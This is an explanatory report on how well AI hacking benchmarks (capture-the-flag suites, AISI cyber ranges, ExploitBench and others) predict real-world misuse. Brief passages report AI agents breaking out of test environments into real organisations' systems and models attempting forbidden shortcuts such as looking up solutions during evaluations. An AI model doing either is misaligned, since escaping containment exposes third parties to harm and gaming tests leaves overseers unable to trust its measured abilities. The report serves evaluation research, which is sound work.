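# How well tests of AI hacking ability predict AI-enabled misuse against real infrastructure

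## What would it mean for a cyber test to predict misuse?

Cyber capability evaluations test how well an AI model can hack. The tester gives a large language model tools, usually a command line where it can type instructions, read the results and try again, and points it at a deliberately vulnerable computer or network. A model that works with tools in this way is called an agent. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them too. Much of the interest in the scores comes from concern about misuse, which means someone deliberately using a model to carry out or assist an attack. The gravest concern is attacks on real infrastructure, meaning live computer systems, including the industrial systems that run power and water.

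A test could predict misuse in a strong sense, meaning that its scores forecast which models will be used in attacks, how often, and what damage will result. It might also only measure hacking skill accurately. A test can do either without the other.

### Puzzles and ranges

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a self-contained hacking puzzle that a player solves by retrieving a secret string of characters, called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) assembles 40 such puzzles from professional-level competitions, in categories such as cryptography, web security and forensics. *Getting Started with CTFs*, a beginners' guide from Florida Atlantic University, describes two styles of competition. In one, players pick separate challenges from a list, and in the other, teams attack each other's machines while defending their own. Cybench uses only challenges of the first style.

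Salesforce's *Get Started with Capture the Flag* has a harmless example. The player receives a letter in which codes replace a few of the characters, turning "lies" into "4cies" and "deciphered" into "de43iphered". The codes are the numbers computers use to store letters, written in hexadecimal (base 16), so 4c is L and 43 is C. Translated in order, they spell "WELCOME", and the flag is CTF{WELCOME}. Professional puzzles are much harder. The fastest human teams took from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours to solve the ones in Cybench.

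A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which someone can safely attempt a whole attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute started with CTFs and then moved on to building ranges. The typical CTF runs on a handful of Linux machines that can all see one another, with few false trails and nobody watching for intruders. In a range, firewalls separate the machines, a document found in one part of the network may be useful in another, and the tester can check for effects other than a recovered string. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours.

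### Realism and grading are separate choices

Cyber tests differ in how closely the task resembles a real attack and in how the tester scores the attempt. Binary scoring records only whether the model finished, while graded scoring gives credit for each stage it reached. Both kinds of scoring are used with realistic and less realistic tasks, though people often speak as if CTFs were puzzles scored as solved or unsolved and ranges were realistic tests with partial credit.

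Cybench can grade the same puzzles in two ways. In "unguided" mode, a model gets 1 for finding the flag and 0 otherwise. In "subtask" mode, the tester asks a series of questions that lead up to the flag, and the score is the fraction the model answers correctly. In one example, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o missed the second of five questions but still found the flag, so it scored four-fifths on a puzzle it had solved. The questions also work as hints, so subtask grading changes the task a little as well as the score.

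Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, graded puzzles without giving hints. They broke ten CTFs into checkpoints taken from published solutions, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on the machine, and had a language model judge from the logs which ones each agent had passed. In preliminary testing no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten, so binary scoring would have put every model at zero. With checkpoints, the best model averaged 35%. (The study had a price ceiling, so this is no measure of the strongest models of 2026. AISI's April tests found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solving 73% of expert-level CTFs.)

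The security firm Irregular runs tests that are about as realistic as laboratory tasks get. It gives models a goal to reach against current commercial software and hardware, without planting a flaw or laying out a route in advance. Irregular scores each attempt as a success or failure, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 63% success rate on the easy tasks. The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, allows the same runs to be scored both by whether the model finishes and by how many steps it completes. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

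Realism is also a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues point out that CTFs run from toy puzzles to accurate simulations of professional hacking. It is useful to treat realism and scoring separately because moving from a solved-or-unsolved CTF to a graded cyber range changes both. If range scores tracked real attacks better, we could not tell from that comparison alone whether the realism or the partial credit had made the difference.

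### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they had to decide what they needed to know about a personality or aptitude test before anyone relied on it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) begins with the criterion, the outcome the tester wants to know about. To study predictive validity, an investigator gives the test, measures the criterion on the same subjects some time later, and computes the correlation between the two. What people do during the test need not matter in itself. An employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

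Testers rely on construct validity when no single outcome can serve as the criterion. A construct is an attribute that a tester supposes someone has and expects to affect test performance, such as proneness to anxiety or hacking ability. The tester needs several kinds of evidence that scores correlate with other signs of the attribute and not with what a rival explanation would predict. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that might measure either anxiety or academic ambition. If its scores barely correlate with vocational goals, ambition becomes a less likely explanation.

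For a cyber test, the construct question might be whether a model that solves most expert-level CTFs can also find and use weaknesses in ordinary systems that nobody arranged as a puzzle. The predictive question is whether, among models released in a given year, those with high scores were later used in more attacks, or worse ones, than those with low scores. A laboratory can make progress on the construct question by running more tests, but answering the predictive question requires records of attacks that show which model the attackers used and what it contributed.

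Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, added that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. The same cyber range result can support the claim that a model can carry a long attack through many steps, but give very little support to the claim that power companies will suffer more attacks next year. Messick also named the two main ways a score can go wrong, and both can affect cyber tests.

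First, a test can be too narrow, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. A set of Linux puzzles leaves out Windows and the work of combining separate skills into one operation. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the firm's scenario tests, reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence.

A score can also change for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. Sometimes this makes a test too easy. Players publish their solutions to public CTFs, as Ghanem notes, so a model may have read the answer in training. The problem is subtler in ranges. Messick warned that realistic simulations are especially exposed to it, because people use clues in a complicated setting to find their way through it. When designers build a planted path, a deliberate route to compromise, into a range, the agent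 is searching for something that certainly exists, whereas an intruder in a real network can follow a promising chain of weaknesses without finding a way to compromise it.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The review split each benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claim its designers make from the result. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which is how CTF flags are scored, and 21% used a metric that allowed partial credit. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure. The review covered all subjects and left out tests that companies and institutes publish outside the conferences, so these percentages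 do not describe cyber tests in particular. The four-part split still applies to them. In a CTF suite, the phenomenon is hacking ability, the task is a set of puzzles and the metric is a string match. Problems tend to start with the claim, when someone concludes that a model will cause attacks because it found the flags.

### From a score to a harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, analyze that step using the standard components of risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating the consequences. Choosing a skill to test identifies a hazard. Measuring the skill covers part of the frequency estimate, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but the test doesn't cover the rest of that estimate or any of the consequences. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark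 Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe one criminal scenario as a chain of six links: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, three probabilities of success, and the damage per attack. They then estimate values for one of the three probabilities.

| Link | What has to be true | What a capability test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model can do the technical work | This, under the conditions of the test |
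| Access | An attacker can get the model to do it, despite refusals, filters and monitoring | Nothing, if testers switch the safeguards off |
| Attacker | Somebody wants to attack and finds the model worth using | Nothing |
| Target | A system within reach has weaknesses the model can exploit | Nothing; the testers supply the target |
| Defence | Defenders fail to notice or stop the attack | Something, if the range includes defenders |
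| Damage | The intrusion causes harm | At most a simulated effect |

Access is the link that people most easily fold into ability. Murray and colleagues separate the two with a conditional probability:

p(success) = p(success | access) × p(access)

A capability test bears on how often attempted attacks succeed, but the amount of misuse also depends on how many attempts are made. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make one attempt a year with a model's help, and one in five succeeds, for a total of 20 successful attacks. A new model doubles the success rate to two in five, but its safeguards block all but ten of the groups. Successful attacks fall to four a year, even though the new model scores higher on the test.

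A weaker model that never refuses may well be more useful to someone planning an attack than a stronger one that does. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. In mid-2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models.

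Lukošiūtė and Swanda list reasons criminals would adopt a model: lower costs, the ability to hit many victims at once, less need for expertise, and a better chance of evading defences. They also note that most of the misuse AI developers had documented by early 2025 involved people asking a chatbot for help with basic tasks such as debugging, whereas many tests measure what an agent can do alone. The relevant measure for misuse is uplift, the difference between what attackers achieve with the model and what they would have achieved without it. A model's solo score is indirect evidence of uplift, because a skilled group might gain little from a model that solves hard puzzles, and a novice might gain a lot from a mediocre one.

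Ranges have favoured the attacker most in the target and defence links. AISI's ranges start with the intruder already having access to the network. In the April tests, they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in those tests, could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had been given network access. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the think tank RAND, calls for evaluations that go beyond CTFs and passive targets and include defenders who respond.

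### Accidents, and industrial targets

Misuse requires a person who intends to attack, but an AI agent can also break into a real system without being asked to. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews disclosures by OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic of cases in 2026 in which agents taking cyber tests got out of the test environment and into real organisations' systems. Such cases need no attacker, and access to the model is no obstacle because the testers provide it, in OpenAI's case without its usual filters. The main barrier is containment. Anthropic's models were told they were in an offline simulation, but they were working in another company's capture-the-flag (CTF) environment that had a live internet connection.

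These events are evidence about ability, since they show that skills used in the test can work on systems that weren't built for testing. But they are not successful forecasts of misuse, and counting them alongside criminal attacks would make the tests look better at predicting misuse than they are.

A similar caution applies to targets. Ordinary company networks hold email, files and payment systems, and the usual harm is theft or extortion. Industrial systems, or operational technology, control physical equipment, so an attacker who wants to disrupt it has to understand the machinery as well as the computers. An intrusion at a water company may involve only the office network. AISI built a separate range, "Cooling Tower", to test attacks on industrial systems, and Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026. AISI added that this did not necessarily show weakness against industrial equipment,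 because the model had got stuck in the office-computing part of the range. In Messick's terms, that part was an irrelevant difficulty when measuring industrial skills specifically. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Why a sound measure can forecast badly

Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money, is the most thoroughly analyzed case of AI ability without matching harm. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, and ChatGPT made that ability widely available in late 2022. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that complaints to the FBI did not rise notably in 2023. An industry group's count of phishing attacks climbed until March of that year and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names.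 The difficulty of writing the emails was probably never what limited the number of attacks. The tests may also have measured the wrong kind of writing, since some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible reply. The figures stop before 2025, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools. But the case shows how a model can have the skill a test measures while the number of attacks depends on something else.

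A test can also seem to fail because a developer acted on its warning. If the developer responds to an alarming score by restricting the model, and the restriction works, few attacks follow and the correlation between scores and attacks weakens, even though the test measured the ability correctly. Conversely, a test can seem predictive when it isn't. Scores on cyber tests have risen year after year, so they will correlate with anything else that rose over the same period, including recorded attacks, whether or not the two are related.

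Low scores are not reliable reassurance either, because a determined attacker may build a better program around the model than the testers did.

Cronbach and Meehl observed that the criterion, the outcome a test is checked against, is sometimes no more valid than the test itself. This is true of cyberattack records, because victims keep quiet, attackers hide their tools, and an investigator may never learn that a model was involved. Messick listed the conditions under which researchers have to do without criterion studies: small samples, unreliable or contaminated criteria, and scores squeezed into a narrow range. Cyber tests can run into all three, and the last occurs whenever the leading models solve nearly everything. In such situations, Messick advised putting more weight on whether the test measures the ability properly and whether that ability matters for the outcome. The second is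 harder to establish for cyber tests because it depends on the links that the tests leave out.

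## What does a capture-the-flag score show, and when does it stop being informative?

A CTF suite is a fixed set of puzzles that a tester gives to one model after another. The score is usually the percentage of puzzles the model solves. CTFs have the longest record of any kind of cyber test, and AISI has results for models going back to November 2022.

### How testers build a suite

Zhang and colleagues took Cybench's 40 puzzles from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. For each puzzle, the model gets a short description of the goal, some files and, in many cases, the address of a server to attack. It works in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. A program then compares the answer with the flag, so nobody has to judge how good the attempt was. Competition puzzles can be hard to get running again, so Zhang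 and colleagues also wrote a script to solve each one, which they rerun automatically to confirm that the flag can still be found.

Cybench measures a puzzle's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition. Competition organisers also give harder puzzles more points, but they set the points before anyone has tried the puzzle. In 2024, first solve time matched how difficult the puzzles were for models. The eight models in the first Cybench study solved, between them, 73% of the puzzles with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none of the slower ones. First solve time is still a rough measure, since it records only the fastest team, and times from different competitions are hard to compare.

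AISI sorts its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) gives the numbers for 70 of AISI's 96 tasks, the subset it uses to compare models over time.

| Tier | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little cybersecurity experience | 18 |
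| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The difficulty labels are approximate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, described apprentice tasks as needing less than a year's experience. A model that succeeds at the expert tier has solved puzzles that would normally require someone with ten years' experience in the field, but this doesn't show that it could do that person's job.

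### The case for puzzles

CTFs are attractive mainly because two testers looking at the same attempt will record the same result. Puzzles are also fairly cheap, so a tester can afford to repeat each one several times and give the same set to every new model. On tasks that it solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $15 per task, whereas a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85. Government testers have used public suites as well as their own. US AISI (2024), the American institute since renamed CAISI, used Cybench when it tested OpenAI's o1.

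Entering a model in a CTF competition also allows a direct comparison with people. Anthropic entered Claude in several during 2025. In one that Airbnb ran in June for about 180 teams from technology companies, Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges within an hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. In two harder competitions, PlaidCTF and a qualifier for the DEF CON finals, it solved nothing. Claude was as fast as elite teams on the challenges it could solve, but extra time helped little with the rest.

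### How far scores have risen

In the first Cybench study, in August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven of 40 puzzles (17.5%). GPT-4o solved five, so the gap of five percentage points between them was a difference of two puzzles.

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives scores for two later models, each with ten attempts at every puzzle. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, solved 35.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% that autumn. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists Sonnet 4.5 at only 55%. The likely reason for the difference is that Cybench's public leaderboard counts success on a single attempt. If a model has probability p of solving a puzzle on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

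1 − (1 − p)^k

A puzzle that the model solves one time in five adds 0.2 to its expected total if it gets a single attempt, and 0.89 if it gets ten attempts and needs only one success. Both scoring methods are valid, but a chart that mixes them will show progress that didn't happen.

By February 2026, scores had little room left to rise. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, gives that model's score as about 100% with 30 attempts per puzzle. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, essentially saturates Cybench, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate the best models.

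Scores on AISI's suite rose similarly. In late 2023, models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and by 2025 the best solved half. No model completed an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt. Each of these would take a human expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could read and write. AISI concluded that some of the latest models were at the limit of what the suite could measure.

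By July 2026, cheaper open-weight models had reached scores that had recently been the best in the world. On the 70-task subset, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four tiers as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

### What a flag leaves out

A captured flag is usually good evidence that a model can find and exploit a certain kind of weakness, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model can carry out the rest of an attack.

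In a capture-the-flag task, the tester has already chosen the target. Cybench's instructions name the machine, and the solution script guarantees that it has a flaw. A real attacker has to choose an organisation, find a machine within reach and judge whether it is worth the effort.

Most puzzles also test only one skill. AISI notes that even its expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks can require dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network. A model that completes each step 95% of the time, and can't retry, will complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time (0.95^20). A model that scores 95% on a set of puzzles could therefore do fairly poorly on whole attacks.

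That calculation is too pessimistic for a model that notices its mistakes and tries something else, but a CTF score gives only limited evidence of whether a model can do this. Solving a puzzle does require recovering from dead ends, but the puzzle is short and the tester can reset it. On a live network, a failed attempt may crash the machine or lock the intruder out. AISI reports that until recently many models stalled early in an attempt, partly because they lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from failures.

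A flag counts the same whether the model avoided detection or set off alarms. Puzzles can be designed to test for stealth, and Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* describes private challenges that do. But avoiding detection isn't one of Cybench's six categories, so a model that scores 100% on Cybench may be very bad at it.

### Could the models have memorised the answers?

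The solutions that players publish can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from another suite, which researchers built from New York University's annual student competition. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 puzzles may just have been harder, but one would expect such a drop if the model had relied on published solutions.

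Cybench used recent puzzles to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. Nearly half came out after December 2023, when the training data ended for all but one of the eight models originally tested. This protection weakens as newer models are trained on later data. The leading models of 2026 came out long after all 40 puzzles, and Zhang and colleagues have put their code and data online, including records of their own runs. A high Cybench score today could reflect skill, memory or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

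Two results suggest that memorized solutions don't explain most of the rise. Scores rose steeply on AISI's suite too, although AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, which makes it harder for solutions to reach the training data. (Its 2024 tests did include puzzles from public student competitions.) Claude also solved half the challenges while competing live in the Airbnb competition, which is hard to attribute to memorization.

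A model with internet access can search for a solution during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes attempted this or another forbidden shortcut. AISI therefore reads the records of attempts before it publishes a score.

### Why a test can be used up before 100%

A suite can also stop distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones before scores reach 100%. Epoch AI notes that mistakes in a benchmark, such as an incorrect problem statement, can put the last few points out of reach or make them a matter of luck.

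When Anthropic ran Cybench in 2025, it left out three of the 40 puzzles because it had trouble getting them to work. If another tester kept three broken puzzles in, no model could score above 37 out of 40, or 92.5%, and a model that solved every working puzzle would appear to have a few weaknesses.

The effect can be much larger in ExploitGym, a newer benchmark that gives models descriptions of 898 real software flaws and asks them to exploit each one, with a secret string as proof of success. Its designers told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as the maximum score, so a model that exploited 52% of the flaws would reach 80% of that maximum.

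Models can also lose points by misunderstanding the rules. In CyberGym, the task is to crash a program using a particular flaw, and a crash through any other flaw earns nothing. Epoch AI suspects that the instructions don't make this clear enough. It considers the benchmark essentially saturated, because the leading models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts.

In the spring of 2026, saturation helped mislead some commentators into arguing that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, since the two had similar scores on many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the scores were similar partly because both models were near the top of the scale. Another reason was that some of the scores came from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including new ones that were still difficult, Mythos Preview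 came out about seven months ahead of the existing trend and GPT-5.5 about two to three months ahead.

### Are public benchmarks exhausted?

Some people in the industry think public tests are already worthless. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the firm had decided by the last quarter of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells continuous AI red teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses in a customer's defences), so it benefits when customers lose faith in free tests. Irregular has a similar interest when it describes its private challenges as much harder than public ones. Outsiders can't easily check that claim because Irregular measures difficulty with an internal scoring system.

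The timing of Slater's claim also depends on whose AI agents took the tests. Armadin had improved its agents with extra training and human expertise. That same autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed almost a quarter of Cybench's puzzles with ten attempts at each, so the benchmark could still distinguish between ordinary models.

By mid-2026 the claim was much closer to the truth, at least for CTFs and the strongest models. AISI and Epoch AI, which don't sell security testing, had both found that older suites were becoming too easy for the leading models. Anthropic seems to have shifted its attention too. When it summarized the cyber results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 later in 2026, it named ExploitGym and other tests that use flaws in real software, and didn't mention Cybench. But Epoch AI counted ExploitGym among the unsaturated new benchmarks, so "every public benchmark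 is useless" was still an exaggeration.

### What a failure still shows

Even a saturated suite is informative when a model does badly on it. Failing an easy puzzle suggests that a model lacks a skill many attacks need, though solving one doesn't show that it can carry out an attack. Developers can use such failures to argue that a model is safe to release. In November 2024, AISI published a template for these "inability" arguments, which try to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

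The argument only works if the model tried to solve the tasks and was allowed to work long enough to succeed. In the original Cybench runs, two Claude models refused some tasks on ethical grounds, and a refusal looks just like a lack of skill if the tester records only the missing flag. A model can also reach its limit on tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) before it finishes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the model solved about 8% of the puzzles only when it could use at least 10 million tokens on each one, so a tester with a lower limit would have recorded all of those as failures.

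A single puzzle also shows little about a model's overall ability. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even as their average scores rise. A model that fails one apprentice-level puzzle may just have an isolated gap in its abilities, but one that fails nearly all of them, over repeated attempts and with a generous budget, is very unlikely to manage a difficult attack by itself. It might still help a skilled attacker who can supply what it lacks.

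Capture-the-flag scores are no longer very informative about the most capable models, because those models rarely fail the easy puzzles. The scores are more useful for small models and for open-weight models that are some way behind. On AISI's 70 tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 matched the stronger Opus 4.6. The older puzzles still separated those two open-weight models in July 2026, months after they had become too easy for the best closed models.

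## How do graded attack scenarios work, and what does partial credit add?

In a graded attack scenario, a tester puts a model inside a simulated network, gives it a goal such as stealing data from a protected database, and records how far it gets. AISI started building these networks, called cyber ranges, when no model could yet solve its hardest puzzles, so it didn't originally build them because the puzzles had become too easy.

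### Why AISI built its own ranges

AISI had chosen CTFs largely for speed. Developers gave it only a short time with each unreleased model, and a program can check a flag. The institute commissioned its own puzzles and adapted public ones, which came with a record of how human players had done. But Ghanem explained in early 2025 that testers could hardly measure progress when they recorded only success or failure. They began by measuring partial progress on the puzzles they already had. They set checkpoints in advance, or had an automatic grader read the logs and summarize where attempts were getting stuck.

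Checkpoints gave more detailed scores, but the puzzles were still unrealistic. Ghanem thought testers could fix any one fault in a CTF, for instance by adding decoy machines or a monitoring system, but AISI mostly chose to build whole networks from scratch. The puzzles left out some tedious work, such as exploring a large network. Ghanem said this is "incredibly boring" for people who enter competitions, but testers could learn a lot from how models handle it.

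AISI also looked at ranges that other people had built. Many were for training humans, so they demonstrated one weakness and contained little to distract the player. Others suited the AI systems of the early 2020s. Software can generate ranges by combining stock weaknesses, but it's hard to produce a coherent organisation that way, with clues in one part of the network that help explain another. Ghanem suspected that good ranges were scarce because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

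AISI's ranges start after the break-in because attackers can get into a network in many ways, and the institute wanted to know what a model could do once inside.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack ends with the theft of sensitive data from an internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses results from the range. That study groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone, whereas AISI's blog posts usually give the average number of steps completed. A model can use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt.

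Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. These are the completions that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported for four models or versions, along with the best result from before Mythos Preview:

| Model | Date of report | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
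| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, updated August | 1 of 10 |

By August, CAISI had reported that four publicly released closed models finished The Last Ones. The two best did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, has only seven steps and ends in a simulated industrial control system. In May 2026, AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The same model finished the 32-step range twice as often, so steps are not comparable between ranges.

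### What a step count picks up

A simple calculation shows why partial credit is useful. Suppose a range has 32 equally hard steps. A model completes each one with probability p, independently of the others, and the run ends at its first failure. The model finishes with probability p^32. Since it completes at least k steps with probability p^k, the average number of steps it completes is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

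| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed | Chance that at least one of ten attempts finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 88% |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | over 99.9% |

When a model's success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, the average number of steps it completes more than doubles, from 4.0 to 8.7. But a tester who gives each version ten attempts will probably see no completions from either, so binary scoring will rate them the same. Completions will stay rare until the model is already quite reliable at each step, and then rise suddenly.

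The binary score is more sensitive when the success rate per step is high. Raising that rate from 95% to 99% less than doubles the average number of steps completed, from 15.3 to 27.2, but almost quadruples the chance of finishing. So a tester learns more from partial credit when models are weak and from completion rates when they are strong.

The results on The Last Ones follow this pattern only roughly. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, Kimi K3 17 and the first version of Mythos Preview 22. If all the steps were equally hard, we would expect models with these averages to complete the scenario in about nine of their 30 combined attempts, but they completed it in only four. The difference could be due to chance, since each model had only ten attempts. It could also be that a few steps were much harder than the rest, so many attempts stopped at the same places.

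Some direct evidence of such obstacles comes from AISI, which found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. The calculation also leaves out retries, which agents can usually make until they run out of tokens.

### Finding out where a model gets stuck

Testers may not know why a model stalled, even when they can see the step where it did. AISI points out that the model may lack the hacking skill for that step or be bad at keeping a long plan going. The cause affects what to fix or worry about next.

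One solution is to grade a single skill finely. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of exploiting a software flaw into 16 capabilities in five tiers. All 41 flaws come from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the software has its normal protections switched on. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that repaired it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. A program, rather than another language model, checks each capability using random values that the tested model can't know in advance.

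The table covers five of the nine models and gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three attempts. The sandbox is a barrier inside the engine that limits what a successful attacker can reach.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Gained some control beyond it | Ran code of its own |
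|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

If only the last column counted as a pass, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 would both score zero. The other columns show that Haiku rarely got as far as triggering a flaw, while GPT-5.5 triggered about two-thirds of them and usually failed at or before the sandbox. A lack of time doesn't seem to explain the failures, since Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns per attempt and the weaker models stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left.

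ExploitBench has realistic targets but covers only one part of an attack. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole networks. Its eight company-style ranges contain 156 internal machines, of which 113 are decoys that play no part in the planned attack. Some ranges also have antivirus software or a simulated defender. The agent earns credit for each machine it takes over, which a program confirms by checking markers on the machines. The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, succeeded on 31.7% of these tasks on average. The top agents took over nearly everything in some ranges but couldn't get beyond the entry point in others.

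Liu and colleagues also varied how much the agent knew. At the hardest level, it received only the address of its starting machine. The next level added a map of the network, and the easiest also added details of the weaknesses. GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 46.3% with more concrete hints, so part of its difficulty must have been finding out where to look. Even with the hints, it failed on more than half of the tasks. In the cases Liu and colleagues examined, agents wasted effort on machines with no useful weakness, or took over a machine and then failed to search it for information they needed later.

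Irregular's CyScenarioBench separates skill from planning by testing models at three levels. A task-level test covers a single skill. A path-level test requires a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and a campaign-level test simulates the full operation, with obstacles and several possible routes. If a model does well at the task level and badly at the path level, it probably has trouble putting the steps together.

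To write a scenario, Irregular studies real incidents and works out what choices the attackers had and what each choice depended on. It maps these in a branching diagram called an attack tree, then builds a new environment around it. Some scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how careful they are about security. The testers record errors such as choosing the wrong branch, pursuing a dead end or losing track of earlier events. Irregular acknowledges that its measures of how errors build up over a long attempt are still coarse.

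Irregular keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of models' training data, but this means outsiders can't rerun the test or judge how closely the scenarios resemble the incidents. Liu and colleagues published AgentCyberRange in full, so other researchers can check it, but future models may well learn the answers.

Some realistic tests don't give partial credit. Irregular's tests against current commercial products, for example, count only success or failure. OpenAI has scored its internal ranges the same way. The safety reports for its 2025 models describe these ranges as simulated networks in which a model receives a goal and a starting point, has to plan an operation that chains several weaknesses together, and passes only if it reaches the goal. OpenAI also varied how much help the model received, but a model that failed just before the end got the same result as one that failed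 immediately. This matters less when the scenarios range from easy to hard, because the number a model passes then serves as a rough grade.

### Steps are not equally hard

Counting steps gives each one the same value. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring system that avoids this by having designers rate how difficult each step would be for a person, normally from 0 to 10, before any model attempts the scenario.

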